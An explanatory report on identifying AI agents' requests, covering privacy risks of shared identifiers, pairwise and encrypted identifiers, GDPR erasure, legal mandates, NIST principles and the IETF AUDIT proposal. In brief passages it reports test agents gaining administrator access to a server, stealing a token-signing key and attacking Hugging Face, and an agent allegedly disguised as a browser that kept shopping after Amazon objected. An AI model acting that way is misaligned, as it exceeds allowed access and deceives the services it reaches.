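The shared server creates the same problem as a company that starts a new trace. Many agents send requests through the server, so investigators can't trace a request at the gateway to the agent that caused it unless the server keeps the link between the two.

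On 10 July, the day before the breach, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. A network address can therefore identify a provider without the agent's cooperation. But OpenAI was also a legitimate customer, so Hugging Face couldn't have known from OpenAI's name alone that anything was wrong. A label identifying the requests as part of a security test would have been a much stronger warning.

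The gateway also has to be better protected than the systems around it. In July, agents gained administrator access to the shared server and stole the key it used to sign access tokens. If that server had also signed session identifiers, the agents could have issued valid identifiers for sessions unrelated to the attack.

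## How identifiers expose users, and how to limit it

If AI providers labelled every request from their agents, most of the labels would belong to people whose agents did nothing wrong. A session identifier such as agency-run-5521 contains no name, and Chan and colleagues accept that it reveals nothing about the user by itself, but they warn that it can still help identify them. An incident report that gives the times and details of a session's activities may be enough for a stranger to work out whose session it was. Services may also press for more information in the ID, such as activity patterns that correlate with abuse.

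### One session at an airline, a clinic and a recruiter

A larger risk is that several services receive the same string. Suppose that a user plans a trip in one conversation with a personal agent, which sends the session identifier run-3308 to every service it contacts:

| Service | What the agent asks for | Does the service learn the user's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | A seat to Lisbon that arrives before noon on 12 November | Yes, for the ticket |
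| Clinic | Advice on flying on 12 November for someone with epilepsy | No |
| Recruiter | An interview in Lisbon that afternoon, kept secret from the candidate's employer | No |

The user's enquiries to the clinic and the recruiter were anonymous, but anyone who obtains all three logs can search for run-3308 and link both enquiries to the name on the ticket. They then know that the named person has epilepsy and is secretly looking for a job.

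A data broker could buy logs, or a thief could steal them. IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2026), a draft about the identities of running programs, warns that applications may log email addresses and access tokens, and that systems with weaker access controls may then receive those logs.

Chan and colleagues compare the problem to cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store in a browser. According to Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026), Netscape engineer Lou Montulli invented the cookie in 1994 so that websites could remember what was in a shopping cart. He designed it to protect privacy, but advertisers later used cookies to follow people between websites, which worked because many sites loaded content from the same advertising company. A shared session identifier would make this kind of tracking easier, since every service would receive the same string directly.

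A session identifier is safer than a long-lived cookie if the session is short. But a chat that the user reopens for months may keep the same identifier. Chan and colleagues expect long-running agents to reveal a lot about their users' preferences. Advertisers or political groups could use this information to influence what a particular agent recommends. Services could also rank users by their agents' histories and unfairly refuse to serve some users.

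### What agent records add to a browsing history

The Lisbon case is based on an example from Flanagan, who compares two things an observer might know. One is that somebody visited several airline websites. The other is that somebody told an agent to find a flight that suited a medical condition, fit a budget, and let them attend a job interview without their employer finding out.

Agent records can show why a user looked at flights, which an observer with only a browsing history has to guess. They can also contain the user's constraints and the decisions the user was willing to delegate. For example, permission to spend up to €500 without asking reveals something about the user's budget, and permission to accept any interview slot suggests that the user badly wants the job. Flanagan points out that no participant necessarily needs all of this information, and worries about who could piece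 it together.

Investigators often need the same details that expose a user. The word "cheap" is the best evidence in the dispute over the business-class ticket, but a seller who reads it also learns that the customer cares about price. Removing the instruction from every record would protect the user but make the dispute impossible to settle. Most of the remedies below therefore limit who can read or match the records.

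### What a delegation chain reveals about a company

Companies have secrets too. Suppose that the booking agency uses two outside suppliers, one to compare fares and one to check for fraud, and sends the airline this delegation chain:

```
["user-123", "cheapfare-3", "agency-agent-7",
 "farescan-2", "fraudcheck-1"]
```

Kühlewind and Birkholz list what an outside company can learn from such data:

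| Value | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | that a larger workflow exists, and roughly how large it is |
| Delegation chain | the name or pseudonym of everyone who took part earlier |
| Parent identifiers | how the steps of the workflow fit together |

The airline also sells tickets itself, so it competes with the agency. After a few thousand bookings, the airline could tell which suppliers the agency uses and when the agency replaces one. Kühlewind and Birkholz stress that this risk is real, because people already use ordinary trace data to profile accounts and to scout systems before an attack.

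### A different identifier for each service

A pairwise identifier is one that only a single service receives. The AI provider can calculate it from the session identifier with HMAC, the keyed function that AgentAnchor uses for its watermark:

identifier = HMAC(key, service ‖ session)

The symbol ‖ means that the provider joins the two texts, preferably with a separator so that different pairs can't produce the same text. For the trip to Lisbon, the provider might get these values (invented and shortened):

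```
HMAC(key, "airline.example|run-3308")    =  81c4...
HMAC(key, "clinic.example|run-3308")     =  f07a...
HMAC(key, "recruiter.example|run-3308")  =  2b9e...
```

The airline receives 81c4 every time this run contacts it, so it can still recognise and report the run, but 81c4 does not appear in the clinic's log.

Nobody can run HMAC backwards, including the provider. To find the session behind 81c4, the provider repeats the calculation for each session in its records until one matches, or looks the value up in a table it saved earlier. The table shows what others could do:

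| Who | What they have | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and clinic together | 81c4 and f07a | The identifiers don't show whether they belong to the same session |
| Thief | the key, but no list of sessions | The session, if its identifier is short enough to guess |
| Thief | the key and the provider's list of sessions | Every session behind every identifier |

With the key, a thief could try every possible four-character session code almost instantly, but guessing a random 128-bit one is hopeless.

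The method comes from OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in to one website with an account from another. Its example joins the service, the account and a salt (an extra value) and hashes the result. *Messages 2.1.1.1.1*, an issue in the standard's tracker, proposed that only the login provider should be able to reverse the mapping and that the salt should be secret. In *Core 8.1*, another issue there, Dzhuvinov reported that developers were copying the example literally and recommended HMAC instead. Dzhuvinov also suggested AES-SIV, a standard form of encryption that lets the provider decrypt an identifier directly, without searching or keeping a table.

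Pairwise identifiers fail if the provider uses the same "service" value in the formula for several companies, because those companies then all receive the same identifier for a given user. Curity's vendor documentation, *Pairwise Subject Identifiers*, describes how this can happen when companies register through a shared template.

Pairwise identifiers make investigations harder because services can no longer match a session by comparing their logs. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used them, Hugging Face could still have reported an identifier to OpenAI, provided that the request named OpenAI openly. But Hugging Face and another victim would have needed OpenAI's help to establish that the same session had attacked both.

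Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest pairwise identifiers only where services don't need to match their records. The clinic and the airline have no reason to match theirs. The agency and the airline need to because they handled the same booking, but they can use the booking's transaction identifier without sharing a session identifier. The provider also has to vary every other value that the services would share. If each access token names the user as user-123, the three services can match their records by that name.

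Pairwise identifiers prevent the easiest kind of matching, but the records may contain other clues. All three services in the Lisbon case have a request about 12 November, perhaps sent within the same minute. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study the risk that agents based on language models can combine scattered clues with public information to identify people in anonymised records. This used to require expertise and a lot of manual work, which protected many people in practice. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) warns that AI can link even identifiers limited to one context to permanent ones. Services should therefore also avoid collecting details they don't need.

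### Identifiers that only an auditor can read

Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest encrypting identifiers to a specific auditor. The AI provider would encrypt run-3308 with the auditor's public key, and each service would store the result without being able to read it. In a dispute, the auditor could decrypt the values from several services and match them without the provider's help.

The encryption has to include fresh randomness each time. Otherwise, the same session identifier would always produce the same encrypted text, which the services could use to match their records. But the randomness also prevents the airline from telling that two requests came from the same run, so it might not notice an agent that sends thousands of them. Sending a pairwise identifier along with the encrypted one would solve this.

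The provider has to choose the auditor before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. If the user lives in Germany and the airline is in Brazil, a court may want a different auditor, who can't decrypt anything without the first one's help. The auditor's private key is also a tempting target, since a thief could use it to match records from every service that had stored such identifiers.

### Opaque references and hashes

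A company can hide its workflow by replacing the delegation chain with a meaningless reference at its boundary. The agency would send the airline a reference such as ref-90ab and keep the full chain in its own records. WIMSE's architecture describes a similar gateway that checks the detailed name of a running program and replaces it with a general one, such as the name of the whole service. This keeps outsiders from learning how the company's systems scale or what happens when one of them fails.

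An investigator who finds ref-90ab in the airline's log has to ask the agency what it stands for. If the agency lost its records or refuses to cooperate, the investigator can't trace the request any further. The agency is also a party to the dispute, so it shouldn't be the only one with the answer. The agency could reduce this problem by giving the airline an encrypted copy of the chain that only an auditor can read.

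Hashes can replace content in the same way. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend this for both conversations and the results of tool calls. An investigator can then check whether a text is authentic, but has to get the text from whoever kept it.

A plain hash doesn't hide a short text. If a clinic's record contains the hash of a diagnosis code, anyone who sees the record can hash every code on the official list and look for a match. The clinic can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and storing that value with the text. Even a well-protected hash reveals that an interaction took place and roughly when, as Kühlewind and Birkholz note. That may already disclose too much if the interaction was an enquiry at a specialist clinic.

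### Proving one fact at a time

Selective disclosure lets someone prove a single fact from a signed credential without showing the rest. *A reference architecture for direct presentation credential flows* (Johansson, Zundel and Cappalli, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants driving lessons, whose software can prove that they are legally old enough without revealing their date of birth.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent proves that it is authorized to access medical data without revealing which agent it is. The paper adds that these techniques are still difficult to fit into existing identity standards and regulations. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could learn whether an agent's standing instructions contain a jailbreak (text meant to disable the model's safety rules) without reading the private details in them.

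Johansson and colleagues require that services can't compare what they received to learn anything the user didn't disclose. SD-JWT, the credential format in their basic profile, makes this difficult because the issuer's signature is the same each time the user shows the credential, so services can use it to match records. The issuer can avoid this by supplying a separately signed copy for each service.

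The draft also requires the user's approval for every proof, which is awkward for an agent that works overnight. But it lets users give a third party limited rights to act for them, so an agent could perhaps receive such rights for a specific task.

Selective disclosure can leave an investigator unable to tell which agent asked a question, if the clinic's log shows only that the agent was authorised. It also protects only facts that the user hasn't revealed yet. Chan and colleagues caution that a company that has information identifying a user can pass it on, deliberately or by accident.

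### The AI provider's copy of the mapping

None of these remedies hides the user from the AI provider, which has records of the account that started run-3308 and the identifiers sent out. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal these records and that overreaching governments could force the provider to reveal who was using a particular system.

Keeping a mapping from identifiers to users creates a risk beyond that of the conversations the provider already has. The conversations are more sensitive than a list of identifiers, but the mapping makes other companies' logs more dangerous, because a thief with both the mapping and a clinic's log can name the patients in it. The mapping could also outlast the conversations if the provider deletes chats after a month and keeps identifiers for years. The provider can limit the damage by deleting the mapping and its key on a schedule, but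 it can then no longer trace old identifiers for anyone, including investigators.

Another way to limit exposure is to split the mapping between agents and users across two organisations. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that does this. The Ministry of Public Security knows the user's verified identity but not which agent belongs to them. The State Information Center knows which pseudonym an agent belongs to but not whose pseudonym it is. To identify the user, a legal authority has to compel both agencies. Platforms and other businesses receive neither half of the mapping.

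He and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is institutional, not cryptographic, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. They argue that having to go through two agencies at least leaves a procedural record. Splitting a cryptographic key among several holders has the same weakness if they are all in one country. He and colleagues therefore prefer user-held credentials in some cases and state escrow in others, depending on whether companies or the state are the greater threat to users.

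The four researchers work for organisations that include the State Information Center. They wrote the paper before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no results from real use. The split would also give little protection against an AI provider that can identify a customer from a payment card and has the whole conversation.

He and colleagues also discuss how often an agent has to identify itself: never, once per session, for each call or for each message. More frequent identification makes more actions traceable but also links more of them together. Their system identifies the agent on each call, but only to services that require it. Under a rule like this, the airline might ask for an identifier when the agent buys a ticket but not when it compares fares, so most of the user's activity would leave no identifier to match.

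### Audit records and the right to erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who can be identified directly or indirectly, including through online identifiers. Pseudonymous data stay within its scope if additional information can link them to a person. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that such data aren't necessarily personal data for every recipient, because some recipients may not reasonably be able to identify the person. The identifier f07a might therefore be personal data for the AI provider, which can trace it to an account, but not for the clinic.

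The regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It also lets people ask a company to erase their data. Auditors, however, would prefer complete records that nobody can delete.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the right to erasure has exceptions. A company may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to make or defend a legal claim. Once the user disputes the business-class ticket, the agency can keep the relevant records. It would struggle to justify keeping every customer's conversations indefinitely in case one of them complains. (A dishonest agency could also cite data protection as a reason for deleting records that incriminate it.)

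A user who plans to claim a refund should be careful about asking for erasure, because it could destroy the only copy of the word "cheap". The GDPR also lets people who need their data for a legal claim ask a company to restrict its use. The company then keeps the data but can do little else with it. The user's agent emailed a colleague in Porto about the trip, so its records contain data about the colleague, who has rights over it too.

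Tamper-evident logs make erasure difficult because deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. A company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting in the chain only a hash of the text and a long random value, as in the clinic's case. To erase the text, the company deletes both the text and the random value. The chain still passes an auditor's checks, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about what the text was. The auditor can confirm that a record existed at a certain time but can no longer read it.

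The identifiers and times in the remaining entry may still count as personal data. If the airline stored 81c4 next to a passenger's name, it can link the entry to that passenger until it deletes one of the two. This is a good reason to keep identifiers out of public transparency logs and blockchains, where deleting them is difficult or impossible. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave detailed rules on redaction and retention to later guidance.

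Users can also keep the evidence themselves, as an exported chat that an auditor checks against the AI provider's hash. The provider can then delete its own copy early. This works well for a customer who wants a refund, but it doesn't help the victim of an attack, because the person who started the agent has a strong incentive to delete the export.

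## Whether agents should be required to carry identifiers

People who misuse agents also have a reason to leave identifiers out altogether, and few harmless agents carry signed ones either. A legislator could respond by making identifiers compulsory. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some actions by agents cause harm for which somebody should answer.
2. Accounts, API keys and IP addresses don't lead to that person or company reliably enough.
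3. If the law required identifiers, they would be present on the actions that matter.
4. The benefit would exceed the burden on users, AI providers and services.

### Harm that somebody should answer for

Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent exceeds its user's budget or discloses a secret during a legitimate task, somebody has to bear the loss. Knowing who took part and what authority each of them had helps to decide who that should be.

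But victims of fraudulent online purchases by agents can sometimes recover their money by disputing the credit card charge, without first tracing the agent or the person behind it. At a 2026 conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson pointed out that credit card rules currently provide the legal protection against these purchases, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

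Card rules cover only payments, so they wouldn't help a company whose database an agent had deleted. They may not help with the business-class ticket either, because the user did ask an agent to buy a flight. The first premise therefore holds, but it supports requiring identifiers only for actions that can do real damage. Chan and colleagues give financial transactions and contact with real people as examples. If an agent reads a public timetable, nobody needs to know whose agent it was.

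### What accounts and addresses can already find

Investigators can trace agents without agent identifiers, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did after the July attack. They can also follow a commercial chain from company to company. The airline can find the agency's account in its log, the agency knows which supplier it paid, and so on.

This method is slow, and it fails at the first company with no records. It also works only if someone can identify everyone in the chain. Srinivasan, a law graduate writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, argues that current liability law assumes a simpler chain, in which one developer builds a system, one company deploys it and one user directs it.

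Suppose that the user's agent comes from company X. It chooses the agency's agent, built by company Y, which calls a fare-comparison agent from company Z. No person selected this combination. Srinivasan identifies three legal doctrines that would be hard to apply:

- *Component parts* is a doctrine of product liability that assumes a manufacturer chose the parts beforehand. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" a product from agents it had never specified.
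- *Respondeat superior* makes a principal, such as an employer, answer for those who act on its behalf. It requires a principal who authorised the action, and that is hard to establish when agents delegate to other companies' agents by themselves.
- *Joint tortfeasors* are parties who share the fault for one injury. To divide the damages, a court needs to know what each agent told the next.

Better records would solve the third problem but help less with the first two. Even with a complete record of the flight, legislators or judges would still have to decide whether X counts as an assembler.

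The second premise is strongest for long chains of agents and for attackers unknown to their victims. It is weak when a company's own agent causes damage inside the company, as at PocketOS, where the founder immediately knew which agent was responsible.

### Agents that users run themselves

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Chan and colleagues distinguish between centralised deployment, where an organisation runs AI systems for its users, and decentralised deployment, where users run them on their own or rented hardware. Many people run open-weight models themselves, using files that the developers publish. These users have no AI provider to attach an identifier, and they can remove any code that a developer included to attach one.

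A legislator could put the duty on someone else. The table compares the possibilities.

| Who has the duty | Agent run by an AI provider | Agent on rented hardware | Agent on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | can attach an identifier to each session | not involved | not involved |
| Cloud company | can name the AI provider | can name the customer, but usually not the session | not involved |
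| User | depends on the provider's software | can attach one, if willing | can attach one, if willing |
| Service | can refuse requests without an identifier | can refuse them | can refuse them |

Only the service can enforce the rule against all three kinds of agent. It would not have to catch every attacker for the rule to be useful, because once most harmless agents have identifiers, a missing one becomes suspicious. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 requests a day from harmless agents and 10 from malicious agents, which never carry identifiers:

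| Situation | Requests without an identifier | Malicious share of those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of harmless agents have identifiers | 9,510 | 1 in 951 |
| 99% of harmless agents have identifiers | 110 | 1 in 11 |
| The same, plus 100,000 requests from people whom the service can't distinguish from agents | 100,110 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a requirement is attractive and how it can fail. If nearly all agents carried identifiers, the service could inspect the 110 unlabelled requests by hand. But an agent that logs in with its user's password and imitates an ordinary browser looks like a person, so its missing identifier wouldn't give it away. The service could tell the two apart only by requiring people to prove they are human.

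Biometric Update reports that iProov, which sells face-recognition checks, has released open-source software that requires evidence an agent can't supply, such as a live face, before an important action goes ahead. Customers might accept a face scan for a large bank transfer, but if every website required one, the scans would expose far more people than agent identifiers would.

A service could also accept identifiers that users create for themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, for example, users with their own web address could publish a key there and sign their agents' requests. The service would recognise a returning agent without learning who runs it. But a banned user could return with a new address and key. To prevent this, the service could accept only identifiers from approved issuers, such as large AI providers or a registry like Visa's. Those issuers would decide who may run an agent,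 and many people who run their own agents do so to avoid depending on such companies.

A secure hardware record would help in some of these cases. OPAQUE, which sells such technology, says that having a model's weights and controlling the computer doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). A cloud company with suitable chips could supply that proof, but a user with an ordinary home computer may not be able to.

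Agents at large AI providers can lack identifiers too. Even under a rule requiring identifiers on requests to services, OpenAI's test agents probably would have lacked them in July. A rule for companies that run dangerous tests, such as a duty to record everything that leaves the test network, would have been more relevant to that attack. The third premise is therefore plausible for payments and bookings through commercial agents, but doubtful for deliberate attacks.

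### Lent identifiers and false accusations

An identifier can lead to the wrong person, for example when the agent or its identifier has been lent, hijacked or stolen. These errors would be more serious if identifiers were required, because users couldn't avoid the risk by declining one, and because police or courts might trust an official identifier too much.

Car number plates have similar weaknesses, since people lend cars and criminals copy plates. They are still useful because they identify someone who has to answer questions. In Britain, for example, the police can require a car's registered keeper to name the driver. An investigator could similarly use an agent's identifier to find out whose records to request, but would still have to prove who gave the instruction.

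The comparison with car owners fails because users have less access to evidence. A car owner usually knows who borrowed the car, but a user whose agent seems to have sent 5,000 spam messages may know nothing about them. The AI provider has the logs that could show a hijacking. If the provider attached the wrong identifier, it also has an interest in blaming the user. A fair rule would therefore require the provider to give an accused user the session records, and would forbid penalties based on an identifier alone.

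### What a requirement would cost

Creating the records takes few resources, so the main drawbacks of requiring identifiers are the work of connecting the systems, the loss of privacy and the loss of services that some people need.

Small shops would have the most trouble supporting agent identifiers. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who is building a product for delegating credentials, describes a consumer whose agent shops at many retail sites. Some of these sites have no OAuth authorisation server and recognise a customer only by a session cookie. Such a site has nowhere to put a signed delegation chain and may receive only the customer's login. A law that required OAuth tokens would force these shops to rebuild their login systems or turn agents away.

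Requiring identifiers could harm people who depend on agents. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If a site slows down or refuses all labelled agents, these users get worse service or lose access, and the label itself may hint at the disability. Encryption and per-service identifiers wouldn't prevent this, because the request would still disclose that an agent had sent it.

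The benefit of identifiers depends heavily on how many AI providers send them and how many businesses, such as airlines, check them. This is a good argument for requiring them, since either side would gain little by starting alone and could otherwise wait for the other.

Other technologies have overcome this problem without a law. Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, which became the norm without central enforcement as people learned about its security benefits and browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted it. Services could encourage agent identifiers in a similar way. They might let agents with identifiers skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, and use the identifiers to track abuse.

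The comparison with HTTPS is encouraging for shopping agents, whose users want websites to let them in, but less so for other agents. HTTPS protects the visitors and websites that use it. But an identifier mostly helps other people find the user after something goes wrong, so someone who plans to send spam won't volunteer one to avoid a CAPTCHA.

The benefit of requiring identifiers could plausibly exceed the burden for commercial agents that spend money or contact strangers, if services let users keep their names and unrelated activities private. Requiring them for every agent and every request is much harder to justify, because the rule would cover millions of harmless searches, while the people it is most important to cover could evade it.

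### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act already requires logs, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, addresses liability. The table shows how both laws apply to the business-class ticket.

| Provision | Duty | Effect on the ticket |
|---|---|---|
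| AI Act, Article 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None, because booking travel isn't a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 19 | The provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months | None, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 26 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months | None, for the same reason |
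| AB 316 | A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously | Could matter in a Californian lawsuit, but requires no records |

If the recruiter in Lisbon used an AI system to rank candidates, the logging duties would cover that system. Six months of logs would also outlast the 30 days that OpenAI keeps API content by default. But Article 12 leaves the format largely open. A company could comply with logs that share no identifier with anyone else's, and the AI Act doesn't require an agent to send its session identifier to a service.

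The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus had postponed the logging duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

The AI Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't require telling people which AI it is. For example, a hotel receptionist who learns that a caller is an AI still doesn't know whom to contact about a false booking.

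Under AB 316, neither the AI provider nor the agency in the flight example could defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Each could still present evidence that the other's agent caused the error. As Srinivasan observes, the law doesn't resolve which of several companies is responsible when their systems interact.

Srinivasan finds a similar gap in the AI Act. If an agent calls another company's tool, responsibility is spread across the model's provider, the system's provider, the company using the agent and the tool's provider. None of them can see the whole chain, and the company using the agent may not know which other agents took part.

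### Limited trials or a mandate

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs and would keep access open to agents without them. A payment service could limit how often an agent without an ID can make transactions. The agent could still pay a bill, but it would take much longer to drain an account through hundreds of small transfers. The service would have to apply the limit to something the agent can't easily replace, or an attacker could open more accounts. Chan and colleagues consider it appropriate for an ID to include the user's identity only in high-stakes uses, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure.

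A voluntary trial would limit the damage if IDs turn out to be useless or harmful. It would also produce evidence that legislators lack, such as how often an ID shortens an investigation and how often it leads to the wrong user. But the companies that volunteer are likely to be the most responsible ones, so a trial could show that IDs work technically without showing what happens when an operator wants to hide.

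The paper also mentions that one company may run a system for a second company, which modifies the system and offers it to users, but it leaves in-depth analysis of this important case for later work.

Srinivasan starts from those chains and wants a legal mandate before serious harm forces courts to improvise. The proposal has three parts:

1. Companies would have to log every transfer of work from one agent to another, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.
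2. Each agent would have a standard, verifiable identity that leads to its developer.
3. Legislators would decide how companies share liability when their agents combine without a person's approval. One option is a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise.

The first part would have produced a record of the agency's request to the airline, which was missing in the flight dispute. But Srinivasan applies it to every transfer, even trivial ones. If a personal agent asked another company's agent to find a clinic for someone with epilepsy, both companies would have to log the instruction. A narrower rule could cover only purchases, changes to important data and messages to strangers.

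Tracing every agent to its developer works poorly for open-weight models. If a fraudster downloads a free model and uses it for scam calls, an investigator needs to find whoever ran the agent, but the trace would identify only a company that never dealt with the fraudster.

A presumption of liability might serve much of the mandate's purpose. If the law presumed the developer of the user's agent responsible for the wrong ticket, that company could escape liability by showing that its agent had asked for "the cheapest seat". It would therefore have a strong reason to keep the message and to work only with agencies that keep theirs. The law wouldn't have to prescribe a log format. A real drawback is that small developers might respond by not letting their agents hire others at all.

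The liability presumption helps customers, who know which agent they used, but it doesn't help someone whose systems an unknown agent has attacked, because they don't know whom to sue. An identifier that leads to the operator would help them more, provided that the attacker's requests carry one.

### Existing standards, new standards and contracts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to work out what form agents' identities should take before anyone requires them. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents and asked for comments. Biometric Update reported that NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of project.

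The respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or create new ones, and Galluzzo said more of them preferred to adapt. A practical reason to adapt is that companies already use OAuth for permissions and SPIFFE to identify running programs, and their staff know how these systems fail. Agents are also running programs, so much of this should carry over to them.

Existing standards work less well where agents differ from other programs. A standard that identifies a running program may not distinguish between two conversations inside it, and Sweeney's small shops lack the OAuth servers that many proposals rely on. Adding to the old standards seems a better way to fill these gaps than building a wholly new system, which would need years of testing and would still have to work with the old ones.

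In October 2026, NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its permissions should be narrow, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

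The principles aren't law. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes NIST's wider initiative on agents as industry-led and aimed at voluntary guidelines. It also claims that the initiative turns the risks of agents into a compliance obligation, which overstates the initiative's legal force. The article is more convincing when it predicts that NIST's guidance will become a standard in practice, because large customers can demand compliance in their contracts.

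Companies are also developing their own forms of evidence. OPAQUE developed TRACE, a specification for a hardware-backed record of the software an agent ran, the policies that applied and the tools it used. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute supported the work, and the Linux Foundation took over the specification in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's code library in ten weeks. Automated systems account for many downloads of such libraries, so this is weak evidence of how many companies use TRACE.

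Contracts work for companies that choose to do business with each other. An airline could refuse to work with any agency that doesn't log its agents' requests, and claim damages if the agency broke the agreement. But someone who receives a scam call has no contract with the caller's AI provider and no chance to negotiate one. Few customers would read a clause about session logs before booking a flight. Rinearson welcomes the industry's work on evidence from agents but thinks trust will need regulation in the long term.

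### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Any of these approaches would be easier if companies recorded the same things in compatible formats. In May 2026, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft proposed an IETF working group for this purpose in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The group would build on the architecture draft that supplied the flight example. The proposal lists OAuth, W3C's trace context and several other existing standards, and the only entirely new piece it names is a data model for the records. In NIST's terms, AUDIT is mostly a proposal to adapt existing standards.

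New IETF groups often begin with a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where engineers discuss whether a problem is worth working on. The proponents announced the draft on 19 May, three days before the deadline for requesting a session, and expected about 100 people to attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the history of Kühlewind's proposal, which gives no reason. It was willing to discuss agents in general, since IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a session on a related proposal in Vienna later that month.

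Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their draft in September, and AUDIT got its session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The 90-minute agenda included three short talks on uses, including agents for private users and agents that set up cloud systems for companies, and excluded presentations of specific solutions. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the group's scope and charter, followed by questions to the room. Such a session only gauges support, and the IETF's leadership decides afterwards whether to create a working group.

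A working group wouldn't make identifiers compulsory either. The draft charter that Kühlewind circulated in May, reproduced in Sweeney's reply, excludes auditing policies and compliance rules and covers only the technical components for them. Sweeney asked for a form of evidence that also works with cookies and API keys. That request matters for any later law, because a law based on a standard designed for large companies would leave out many of the shops where agents buy things.

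### Services that want to keep agents out

Services may want identifiers for commercial reasons as well as to find the source of harm. Flanagan describes an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. A shop that earns money from these has a reason to detect and refuse such an agent, even if the agent causes no harm.

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in a federal court in California over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon claimed that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and had continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user with the user's permission, and it accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

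In March 2026, the judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the agent's use of password-protected accounts. The judge found strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither decision was a final judgment on Amazon's claims.

Amazon has legitimate reasons to want agents identified. It has to protect accounts from fraud, and it may have to correct the order if an agent buys the wrong thing. But it also sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, so it could use the same identifier to block a competitor.

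Under Chan and colleagues' rule, agents without IDs would keep their access, but a shop could still turn away an agent that honestly identifies itself as Comet. Companies would then learn to leave the identifier out. A legal requirement would prevent that, but without any limit on refusals, it would give large websites a veto over which agents their customers may use.

Legislators could require agents that make purchases to carry an identifier, and also bar large shops from refusing identified agents merely because they skip advertisements. Shops could still refuse them for fraud, abuse or excessive traffic. Courts would have trouble telling these motives apart, since a shop can almost always point to some security risk. But the shop would at least have to give a reason, and the agent's maker could challenge it using the shop's own records of the agent's actions.
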